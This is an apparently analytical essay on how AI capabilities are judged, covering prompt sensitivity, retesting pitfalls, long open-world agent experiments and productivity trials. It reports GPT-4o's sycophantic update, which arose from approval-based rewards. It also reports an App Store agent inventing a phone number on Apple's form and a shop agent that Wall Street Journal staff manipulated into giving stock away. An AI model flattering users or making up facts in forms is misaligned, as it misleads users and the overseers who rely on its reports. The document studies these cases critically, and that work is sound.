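Users also learned how much the output depended on the prompt. For the blog post *GPT-3* (2020), an early user ran four prompts for the opening of a story five times each to show that slightly different wording could produce radically different quality. Prompts also affected formal test results. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a benchmark about the meaning of words in context, but it scored above 70% with better prompts.

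Chess is a clearer case, because the same person first missed the ability and then found it. Grant Slatton expected GPT-4 to play at a rating of about 1000, but it lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead, even when Slatton described the board and let the model reason step by step. Slatton concluded that GPT can't play chess, but Slatton (2023) took this back after trying another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, in September 2023. That model, which continues a text instead of chatting, played at a rating of around 1800, the level of a good club player, and never attempted an illegal move.

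Four days later, *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) described a more careful test. Carlini gave the model the moves so far in standard notation and had it predict the next one. It played well in positions that had never occurred online, and made at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one. Carlini then gave it chess puzzles, preceded either by the real moves that had led to the position or by a legal but absurd sequence that led to the same position. The model did only half as well after the absurd moves. It may have predicted weak moves because the absurd ones resembled the play of weak players, or it may have failed to track the board.

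Willison (2024) later pointed to a likely source of the skill. An OpenAI paper disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar data, its chess skill was real but was weaker evidence of general reasoning than it first seemed.

In April 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper showed OpenAI's o3 a photograph of a beach, and o3 correctly named the beach, which is in Monterey, California. The blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether o3 had cheated, and tried harder pictures in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025). All but the first were old personal photographs that had never been online. Alexander removed the hidden location data, flipped the pictures and used Piper's very long prompt.

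| Photograph | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal |
| Student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as an example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of brown water | Mekong River, Thailand | Ganges, India |
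| Suburban house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The first two guesses were remarkably accurate, but most of the others were wrong. *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* collects results from Alexander's readers, which were also mixed. In the most thorough test, o3 came within about 3 km on four of ten photographs and missed by 3,800 km or more on three. The median error was about 250 km. The reader who ran the test concluded that o3 was best at tourist spots, which would explain its success in Nepal. When another reader showed it mountains in Kyrgyzstan, it guessed Colorado.

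These users drew attention to the ability more than they discovered it. At least two benchmarks for locating photographs already existed, and o3 led neither of them. Later benchmarks support much of what the users found. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models rival the best human experts at locating photographs but are worse at explaining which evidence led to the answer. So o3 may not have recognized the beach the way it said it did, from things like the colour of the sand. *Where on Earth?* (2025) reports that models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others, which fits the complaint about Kyrgyzstan. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) found that a human expert still does better than the best of 23 agents when the agents have to move around and look for clues. Many of the agents' failures came from never committing to an answer.

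### Questions that GPT-3 failed

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of reality, and printed six of its mistakes. In one, the prompt described someone with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

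Marcus and Davis published all 157 results of their GPT-3 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 answers in between. An acquaintance ran the tests for them because OpenAI had not given them access to the model. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the questions to be hard and had kept only those that AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, got wrong. GPT-3 itself answered 45% of these questions reasonably, so many of the game's failures had depended on the setup.

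The full list also shows how much the model's settings mattered. Most prompts went through GPT-3 twice, once at a setting where it always gives the continuation it rates most probable and once with some randomness. Two of the article's six mistakes occurred at only one of these settings. For a prompt about a table too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half at the first setting but taking the table apart at the second. For a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it gave a sensible continuation at the first setting but switched to a story about a cremation association at the second. In both cases the article printed the failure, and the success appeared only in the online list.

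In June 2022 Alexander tried the six prompts on a newer GPT-3 for *My Bet* (2022), and it got four right and one half right. It also passed five to seven of nine questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, depending on how strict the marking is. Rewording helped with others. Marcus had expected "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" to continue with "English", and both models wrote something else. But people rarely announce that they speak their own country's language, and when Alexander instead asked for the likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered English.

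But Alexander had retested only the failures, which makes any model seem to improve. Suppose a model answers every question by tossing a coin. It fails half of them the first time and passes half of those on a retest, so its score on them rises from 0% to 50% although the model hasn't changed. Marcus and Davis therefore reran their whole list and published the results in Communications of the ACM. The newer model got 50% right, compared with 45% for the older one. With 157 answers, that difference could easily be luck. The newer model gave fewer absurd replies, but it got some questions wrong that the older one had got right. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, the 2020 model answered seven and the 2022 model answered five.

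The next large model, GPT-4, did much better and answered all 15 questions from Alexander's post correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. By then the questions were famous, and some readers suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on them. Others doubted it, since web pages discussing the questions mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers. GPT-4 also correctly answered reworded versions of a couple of the questions, which is weak evidence against memorization.

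Before GPT-4 came out, Marcus argued in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that particular examples don't matter much, because the general weaknesses remain and new examples are easy to find. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. This is a reasonable claim about reliability, but if later models can pass every one of the old examples without disproving it, those examples were never strong evidence for it. The tests showed fairly well how unreliable GPT-3 was in 2020, but they were a poor guide to what larger models of the same kind would be able to do.

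Retesting can mislead a sceptic too. In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got contradictory answers. In March it answered sensibly, and other bad answers seemed to improve overnight. Smith concluded that OpenAI was paying people to rewrite them. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) recounts that OpenAI denied this and Smith withdrew the claim. The changes were more likely due to an updated model and chance. When a commenter asked one of the questions several times in a row, the answer kept changing.

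### What one success or one failure proves

One successful prompt shows that a model can do a task, but one failed prompt doesn't show that it can't, because a different prompt might work. This is why Slatton's first result was so misleading and the second so informative. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT playing at a rating of around 1000 with a suitable prompt, although videos of it making illegal moves were popular in 2023.

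A failure, like a low benchmark score, is stronger evidence against a model once people have tried many prompts, settings and tools. It also matters more to someone who just wants to use the model. If GPT-3 fails when an ordinary person asks an ordinary question, it is a bad tool for that person, even if an expert could get a better answer. Marcus and Davis argue that a wrong answer to a simple question shows gaps in the model's understanding, which is true if "understanding" means getting such questions right however people ask them.

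Many reported successes are weak evidence because they could reflect retries, selective sharing or luck. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* warns that casual users can delete a bad answer and try again. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). People then tend to share their striking results, and readers pass on the most striking of those. How much this matters depends on the task. Random moves would not beat a 1700-rated chess program however many times someone retried, so one win is impressive, but a correct answer to the frog question could be a lucky guess. Even without retries, a handful of trials is consistent with a wide range of success rates, as the arithmetic in the first section showed.

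Memorized answers are harder to rule out. In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 could solve tests of whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In a typical test, someone moves a toy while its owner is away, and the child has to predict where the owner will look for it. Marcus and Davis objected that the two classic papers on these tests have more than 11,000 citations, so GPT-3's training data almost certainly included many discussions of them. ChatGPT failed a version that used a bookmark instead of a toy. Marcus and Davis advise testers to avoid well-known puzzles and to ask follow-up questions when an answer seems slightly off.

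The answer can also leak in from outside the prompt. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, had to turn off ChatGPT's memory to stop o3 from using earlier conversations to work out where he was. Sam Patterson, a strong player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, planted false coordinates in photographs to see whether o3 would rely on them. Willison (2025) reports that o3 detected the mismatch between the coordinates and the scenery. o3 also narrowly beat Patterson over five rounds, although it made the better guess in only two of them. Alexander thought those photographs were too easy to reveal much, since about half contained signs with place names.

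### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in which testers' impressions were more accurate than the measurements concerns a model's behaviour rather than its capability. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

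OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on sets of test questions, has experienced staff spend a long time on vibe checks, and runs A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and OpenAI compares their reactions with everyone else's. The test scores generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

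In training this version, OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this reward helped weaken the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also measured approval, so they were unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that a company like OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and thinks researchers find it very hard to let a gut feeling overrule those signals. Willison (2025) considered trusting the signals over gut feeling OpenAI's biggest mistake. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong call. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and to block a release over concerns from that testing even when the A/B tests look good.

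That seems right, but none of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI didn't publish how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out fine. If they usually do, a vague warning is weak evidence by itself. It would still have been a good reason to spend a few more days finding out what was bothering them.

### Does a pleasant personality pass for intelligence?

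In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) suspects that developers can easily make a model seem smarter by giving it a better personality, and that this explains most of the affection for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ruthenis had a similar experience with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Some of its summaries at first seemed intelligent and dense with information, but Ruthenis later decided that most of them were well written but poor in substance.

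This claim rests on one person's experience and a guess about everyone else's. The GPT-4o update and the emoji-filled version of Llama 4 Maverick show that people reward a pleasing manner, but liking an answer is different from thinking that the model is capable. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving people the same content in a warm and a neutral tone and asking how capable each model seems, but none of these cases included such a test.

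First impressions can also underrate a model. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the general reaction was very negative. Three months later, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke considered it very strong at long coding jobs and preferred its coding version to the rival Claude model because it solved more hard problems. Goedecke also admits that it would be hard to think of a model with GPT-4o's chatty style as very smart, so a friendly personality may put some people off. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Ruthenis's, that style can raise or lower first impressions and regular use corrects at least some of the error.

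Even regular users may not notice further progress in conversation once a model knows more than they do about a subject. Goedecke compares testers to a weak chess player who already loses to programs from the early 1980s. To that player, chess programs seem to have stopped improving decades ago.

### Using the same test every time

Some testers give the same prompt to every new model. Simon Willison asks for an SVG drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, which the model has to write as code. Ethan Mollick asks image generators for an otter using wifi on a plane. Because the prompt stays the same, anyone can compare results from several years and see the improvement. For a fair comparison, the tester also has to keep the settings and the number of attempts the same, since it would be misleading to compare the best of ten pelicans from one model with the first from another.

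These tests saturate, just as benchmarks do. Early pelican drawings were easy to rank, but Goedecke asks whether a good drawing with the pelican's feet on the pedals is better than one with spokes in the wheels. Word puzzles have the same problem. Goedecke recalls that a question about a ball in a box in someone's pocket once fooled models. Testers now need more devious questions, which reveal less about how strong a model is.

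The test becomes less reliable as it becomes well known, because a developer who knows that thousands of people will look at the pelican has a reason to train for it. Even if nobody does so on purpose, developers train models on web data, which comes to include pelican drawings, their code and comments on their faults. A tester can check for this by asking for other animals on other vehicles. If the pelican is much better than the rest, training probably explains the difference. But a new prompt has no earlier results to compare with, so the tester also has to run it on older models while they are still available.

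Programmers can avoid some of these problems with a private set of tasks that can be graded automatically. Carlini built one from nearly 100 requests he had made to AI models, and grades most answers by running the code. ezyang recommends doing the same in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, and adds a task only when a leading model has failed it. One such task is to write a program that turns a recording of a command-line session into plain-text frames. The model got the timing of the frames wrong until ezyang explained how the original software grouped them.

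Collecting only failures keeps the tasks hard enough to be useful, but it has the same flaw as Alexander's retest. If all the tasks come from one model's failures, a rival that is no better will seem to beat it. Running the old model again alongside the new one and comparing the fresh results fixes this. ezyang would also like people to publish their sets, so that developers can see what users need and improve their models. That may well produce better models, but the published tasks would be much less useful for measuring them.

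Most of these sets contain small, self-contained tasks because those are easy to grade. ezyang mostly uses AI to change existing projects, and testing that requires a saved copy of the whole project and a way to run it. Goedecke instead gives a new model whatever problem he is already working on and compares its solution with his own. This is close to the work he cares about, but he has to solve each problem himself to judge the result, so it can take him months to form an opinion of one model.

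## Long real-world tasks studied one at a time

A short prompt can't show whether a model can finish a job that takes a week. To find that out, researchers have to give an agent the whole job and then read through what it did. Kapoor and colleagues, who named such tests open-world evaluations in May 2026, surveyed ten examples from the preceding year or so. They set them apart from benchmarks on five dimensions:

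| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | closed test environment | live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | minutes or hours of human work | days or weeks of human work |
| Number of tasks | a large set | one or a few |
| Human intervention | only to set up the test | allowed when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test |
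| Method of evaluation | one average score | close reading of the agent's logs |

An experiment can belong in this category without matching the right-hand column in every row. In February 2025, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the video game Pokémon Red on a livestream. The game is a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues include the experiment because it was a single long task that people judged by watching the agent play. The agent got stuck in one part of the game for about 80 hours, while most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours.

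### Average and best-case performance

A benchmark measures how well a model does on average at tasks that the benchmark's makers can specify exactly and grade automatically. Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks are a poor source of early warnings. Developers can train a model for any task specified this exactly, so scores may rise faster than ability at messier work. Testers who run hundreds of tasks also can't spend thousands of dollars on each one, so scores may understate what a model could do with more money and help. People who have to prepare for abilities that are still expensive and unreliable need to know the best a model can do.

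An agent's best result can be much better than its average result. Suppose an agent succeeds at a job 5% of the time and each attempt costs $25. It would score 5% on a benchmark, and few people would hire it. But 50 attempts would cost $1,250 and have a 92% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). That is a good deal for a hacker who needs only one way into a computer system. It is a much worse deal when an expert needs two days to tell a success from a failure, because someone would have to check all 50 results.

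Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers report figures such as the success rate for a given budget, along with the best result. Few open-world evaluations so far include enough runs to calculate such figures.

### An app in the App Store

The iPhone app mentioned earlier came from Kapoor and colleagues' own first experiment. They asked for a simple app because they were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork: obtaining certificates, posting a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers also did two dry runs, which stopped before the agent submitted anything to Apple.

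In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes and $25 to write a breathing-exercise app, post the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later, and in the meantime the agent spent about $975 checking whether Apple had decided. The researchers had set it to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the higher rate would have cost $8,400.

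People intervened five times. Four of these had nothing to do with the agent's ability: OpenClaw crashed once, Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs such as two-factor login, and a person had to approve the app's release. The fifth, over the mislaid Apple credentials, was avoidable. After a team member prompted it, the agent found a key in a hidden folder and carried on.

The researchers found another mistake only when they read the logs, and a pass-or-fail test would have recorded the run as a clean success. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent made one up, using a number reserved for fiction, instead of asking for one as it had asked about the credentials. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent the number.

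The app works, and Apple approved it even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an agent can get an app published, but only weak evidence that it can make a good one. It also doesn't show how the agent would handle a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections.

Even so, the result is useful to Apple. A spammer would pay the setup cost once and could then submit further apps for about $25 each, checking on them once a day. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the experiment four weeks before they published it.

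### A compiler and a shop

A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a computer can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in early 2026. The work took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

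Carlini, who works at Anthropic, wanted to find out what models could "just barely achieve", and had given the same project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could hardly produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Repeating the task makes the result more informative than a single demonstration, although the team of parallel agents was new and may account for some of the improvement.

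It is harder to say how much of the success is due to the model. Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but put most of his effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he built a test that compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with Claude's, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. Most software projects don't have a finished program of the same kind to check against. The new compiler also relies on GCC to compile the code for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that step was nearly twice as large as Linux allows.

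People disagreed about how good the compiler was. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the first issue on the project's public page is titled "Hello world does not compile". Carlini admits that the compiled programs run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and that fixing one thing often broke another. Kapoor and colleagues say people disagreed because those who compared the compiler with anything agents had built before found it impressive, while those who compared it with what a good compiler engineer would deliver were disappointed.

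The experiment has proved to be a good early warning. In October 2026 the developer Theo Browne published a compiler for another language, TypeScript, which Claude Opus 5.5 had rewritten in Rust. According to AI Central's *Self-Improvement* (2026), the rewrite took two weeks, cost about $24,000, and passes all 181,711 tests carried over from the original. An earlier attempt with OpenAI's Codex had cost more than $420,000 and reached about 84% compatibility. AI Central presents the difference as a measure of a year's progress, but Browne also changed the tool and started from scratch, and one attempt with each tool can't show how much each change contributed. Rewriting an existing program is also easier to check than designing a new one. Browne says he never read the code, so the tests are the main evidence that it works.

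Some real-world tasks, such as running a shop, have no test suite to score them. In June 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small store in Anthropic's office, where it managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers for several weeks. It lost a lot of money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and more locations, the business made a profit each week. Kapoor and colleagues report that staff at the Wall Street Journal then manipulated the agent into giving everything away.

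It is unclear how much of the improvement from losses to profits came from better models, because the locations and customers also changed between the two phases. The Journal's test also shows that whether an agent can run a shop depends heavily on who the customers are. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco, where it has to hire people and make a profit.

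### Six days on an unpublished research question

Apps, compilers and shops provide some outside sign of success, such as Apple's approval or a profit. Original research often doesn't, which makes it harder to do and to grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on original research with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training. The papers' own authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

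The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate compute credits, and full web access. The paper is dated August 10, 2026.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers, or weights. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The agent had to design an alarm that could detect, without knowing the right answers, when such a model becomes less accurate on new data. On the conference's 1-to-6 scale, the personality paper scored 2 (reject) and the tables paper scored 1 (strong reject).

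Both agents began well. They reviewed the literature, and their first ideas were similar to ones the original authors had tried. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing computers without help. But they gave up on good ideas too quickly. The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods and settled on one after five hours. The tables agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, dropped them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days arguing that no such alarm was possible. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

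Criticism didn't help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewer they had set up themselves never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started over. Fable 5.2 had a similar fault when it wrote the 182-page paper for Mollick, adding an analysis for every objection.

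The agents also lost track of their instructions and budgets. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, and one declared itself finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

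Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections surprised few of them. The engineering was more surprising, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, and neither agent did. Most also expected selective reporting, but the researchers found no sign that the agents had made their results look better than they were. Both agents had abandoned more marketable claims when their evidence went against them.

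### How much the rejections prove

Two failures in two tries are weak evidence on their own, since they rule out only success rates above about 78% at 95% confidence. The logs are much better evidence because they show the same specific faults in both runs. To test whether the scaffold caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. This agent did better in finding a real dataset, but again its experiments were too small and its work contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up the full $3,000 in just over two days.

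The repeat run also helps in judging whether a bug affected the results. The bug, in OpenClaw, kept crashing the Opus 4.8 agents, which lost some of their working memory with each restart. This happened 14 times in the tables run and five times in the personality run. The researchers doubt that it mattered, since the two papers were about equally poor. The run with more crashes did get the lower score, but two runs can't show that the crashes caused it. The agent in Codex had similar trouble without this bug, which is a better reason to think the crashes weren't decisive.

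The study didn't test a human researcher under the same six-day limit. The original authors had worked on their questions for months and used far more computing power. The study shows that these agents couldn't produce a good conference paper in six days, which many people couldn't do either. Kirgis and colleagues expect that with more time, the agents would only have written longer papers with the same flaws. The unspent budgets support this, but the study didn't test it.

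The result describes Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so it would be a mistake to quote the result as a lasting limit on AI.

### Later evidence on AI research

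In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning.

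OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed with estimates of how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. It also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. These are OpenAI's internal estimates, and a task that takes a few hours is far less work than a whole paper. The estimates fit the summer study fairly well, since in both, agents were much better at some parts of research than at others. They also suggest that the summer study's results may soon be out of date.

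A much larger experiment covered whole papers. From August to November 2026, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies, mostly on AI. People chose the broad themes and the agents did the rest. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian report, gives the scores from a test in which two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with similar human papers, without knowing which were which.

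| Quality (out of 10) | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The high marks for rigour deserve some suspicion because AI judges tend to favour AI writing, and the project found that reviewers who reran the code caught errors that AI reviewers missed when they read only the text. The lower marks for novelty are more convincing because they go against that bias. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports a wider gap on a more concrete measure, with 89% of the human papers introducing a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Agents also often overstated what a negative result proved, as Nguyen had complained.

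The weakness in original work also appeared in a sample hundreds of times larger, with newer agents and different judges. A similar gap remains in real office work, where none of the six models in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) met the company's standard for employees.

How much this slows AI progress depends partly on whether developers can improve AI mainly by raising scores that a computer can check, in which case agents may not need much originality. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is of that kind. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the same team argue that the remaining human work would become a bottleneck. If agents did half the work 100 times faster and the other half took as long as before, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast. If agents did 99% of the work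 at that speed, research would go about 50 times as fast, so the argument depends on the share of work that agents can do, which nobody has measured well.

### Weaknesses and remedies

The graders in the shadow evaluation were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own favoured answers to the questions. One of them, David Africa, wrote in a side note that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but an outside grader might not have marked it down for that. The core team also openly doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

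Blind review has its own problems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones. In this case the main faults, such as the page limit and calling something "impossible" after a few failed attempts, don't depend on the graders' taste. But bias could easily decide the result for papers of middling quality. Mixing in unlabelled papers by people who had worked on the same question for the same six days would help control for this bias.

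Human help makes a success weaker evidence of what AI agents can do alone. The compiler agents had help from Carlini's tests and the GCC comparison, so there is some doubt about what they could have done without it. Help also makes a failure stronger evidence of the agents' limits. In the research study, people gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly, but the graders still rejected both papers.

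None of these experiments can rank models. GPT-5.6 Sol found better data than Opus 4.8 on the tables question, but each model had only one full attempt, and the two used different scaffolds. A reader of the AI as Normal Technology essay pointed out that managing time and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as the model.

Repeating a test later doesn't solve this, because the conditions change. Apple may review apps differently next year, and an agent could find the published account of the first attempt. The personality paper is now public, so a new model with web access could read the answer. Testing on unpublished papers avoids that, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

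Kapoor and colleagues recommend six practices. Testers should:

- state exactly which ability they are testing
- record every human intervention and the reason for it
- analyse the agent's logs and publish them
- monitor the agent while it works
- do dry runs first
- report the cost

A clear statement of the ability under test would have prevented much of the argument about the compiler. A record of interventions lets readers decide what counts as help. Live monitoring might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it. Published logs let outsiders check the researchers' interpretation, though not rerun the experiment. Logs can also be so long that even careful readers miss things, and the research study's team spent over a hundred hours on its logs.

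These practices make a single run easier to interpret, but the sample is still one run. They can also conflict with the need to keep questions secret. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's version and its detailed logs because the original tables paper was still unpublished when they published their results.

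## Trials that compare test scores and impressions with results in use

In the research experiments above, people mostly left the agents alone. In ordinary use, a person chooses the task, writes the prompts and decides what to keep, so the results depend partly on that person. Several studies have measured these results and compared them with what users believed or how the models scored in tests. In other studies, experts judged a model's finished work by the standard they would apply to a colleague's. The results were often worse than the test scores or users' beliefs suggested, but not always for the same reason.

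### Developers who felt faster and were slower

In a trial in the first half of 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their usual work on open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, which recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript.

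Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before the toss and measuring only how long they took.

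The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts' predictions were even less accurate. On average, 34 economics experts predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The researchers calculated the slowdown from hours the developers had logged themselves, yet those same developers believed AI had saved them time. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest (the correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6). But none of them did the same task both with and without AI, so they never saw how much time it saved or added on a given task. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

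Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also slowed down more on tasks they knew well. The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. That lack may matter less to a newcomer or on a small new project.

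The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 95% range runs from 2% to 39% longer. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

### How the finding has changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published the results, based on more than 800 tasks:

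| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer ranges include the possibility of no effect. METR considers the data unreliable in any case, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

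Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Together they take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

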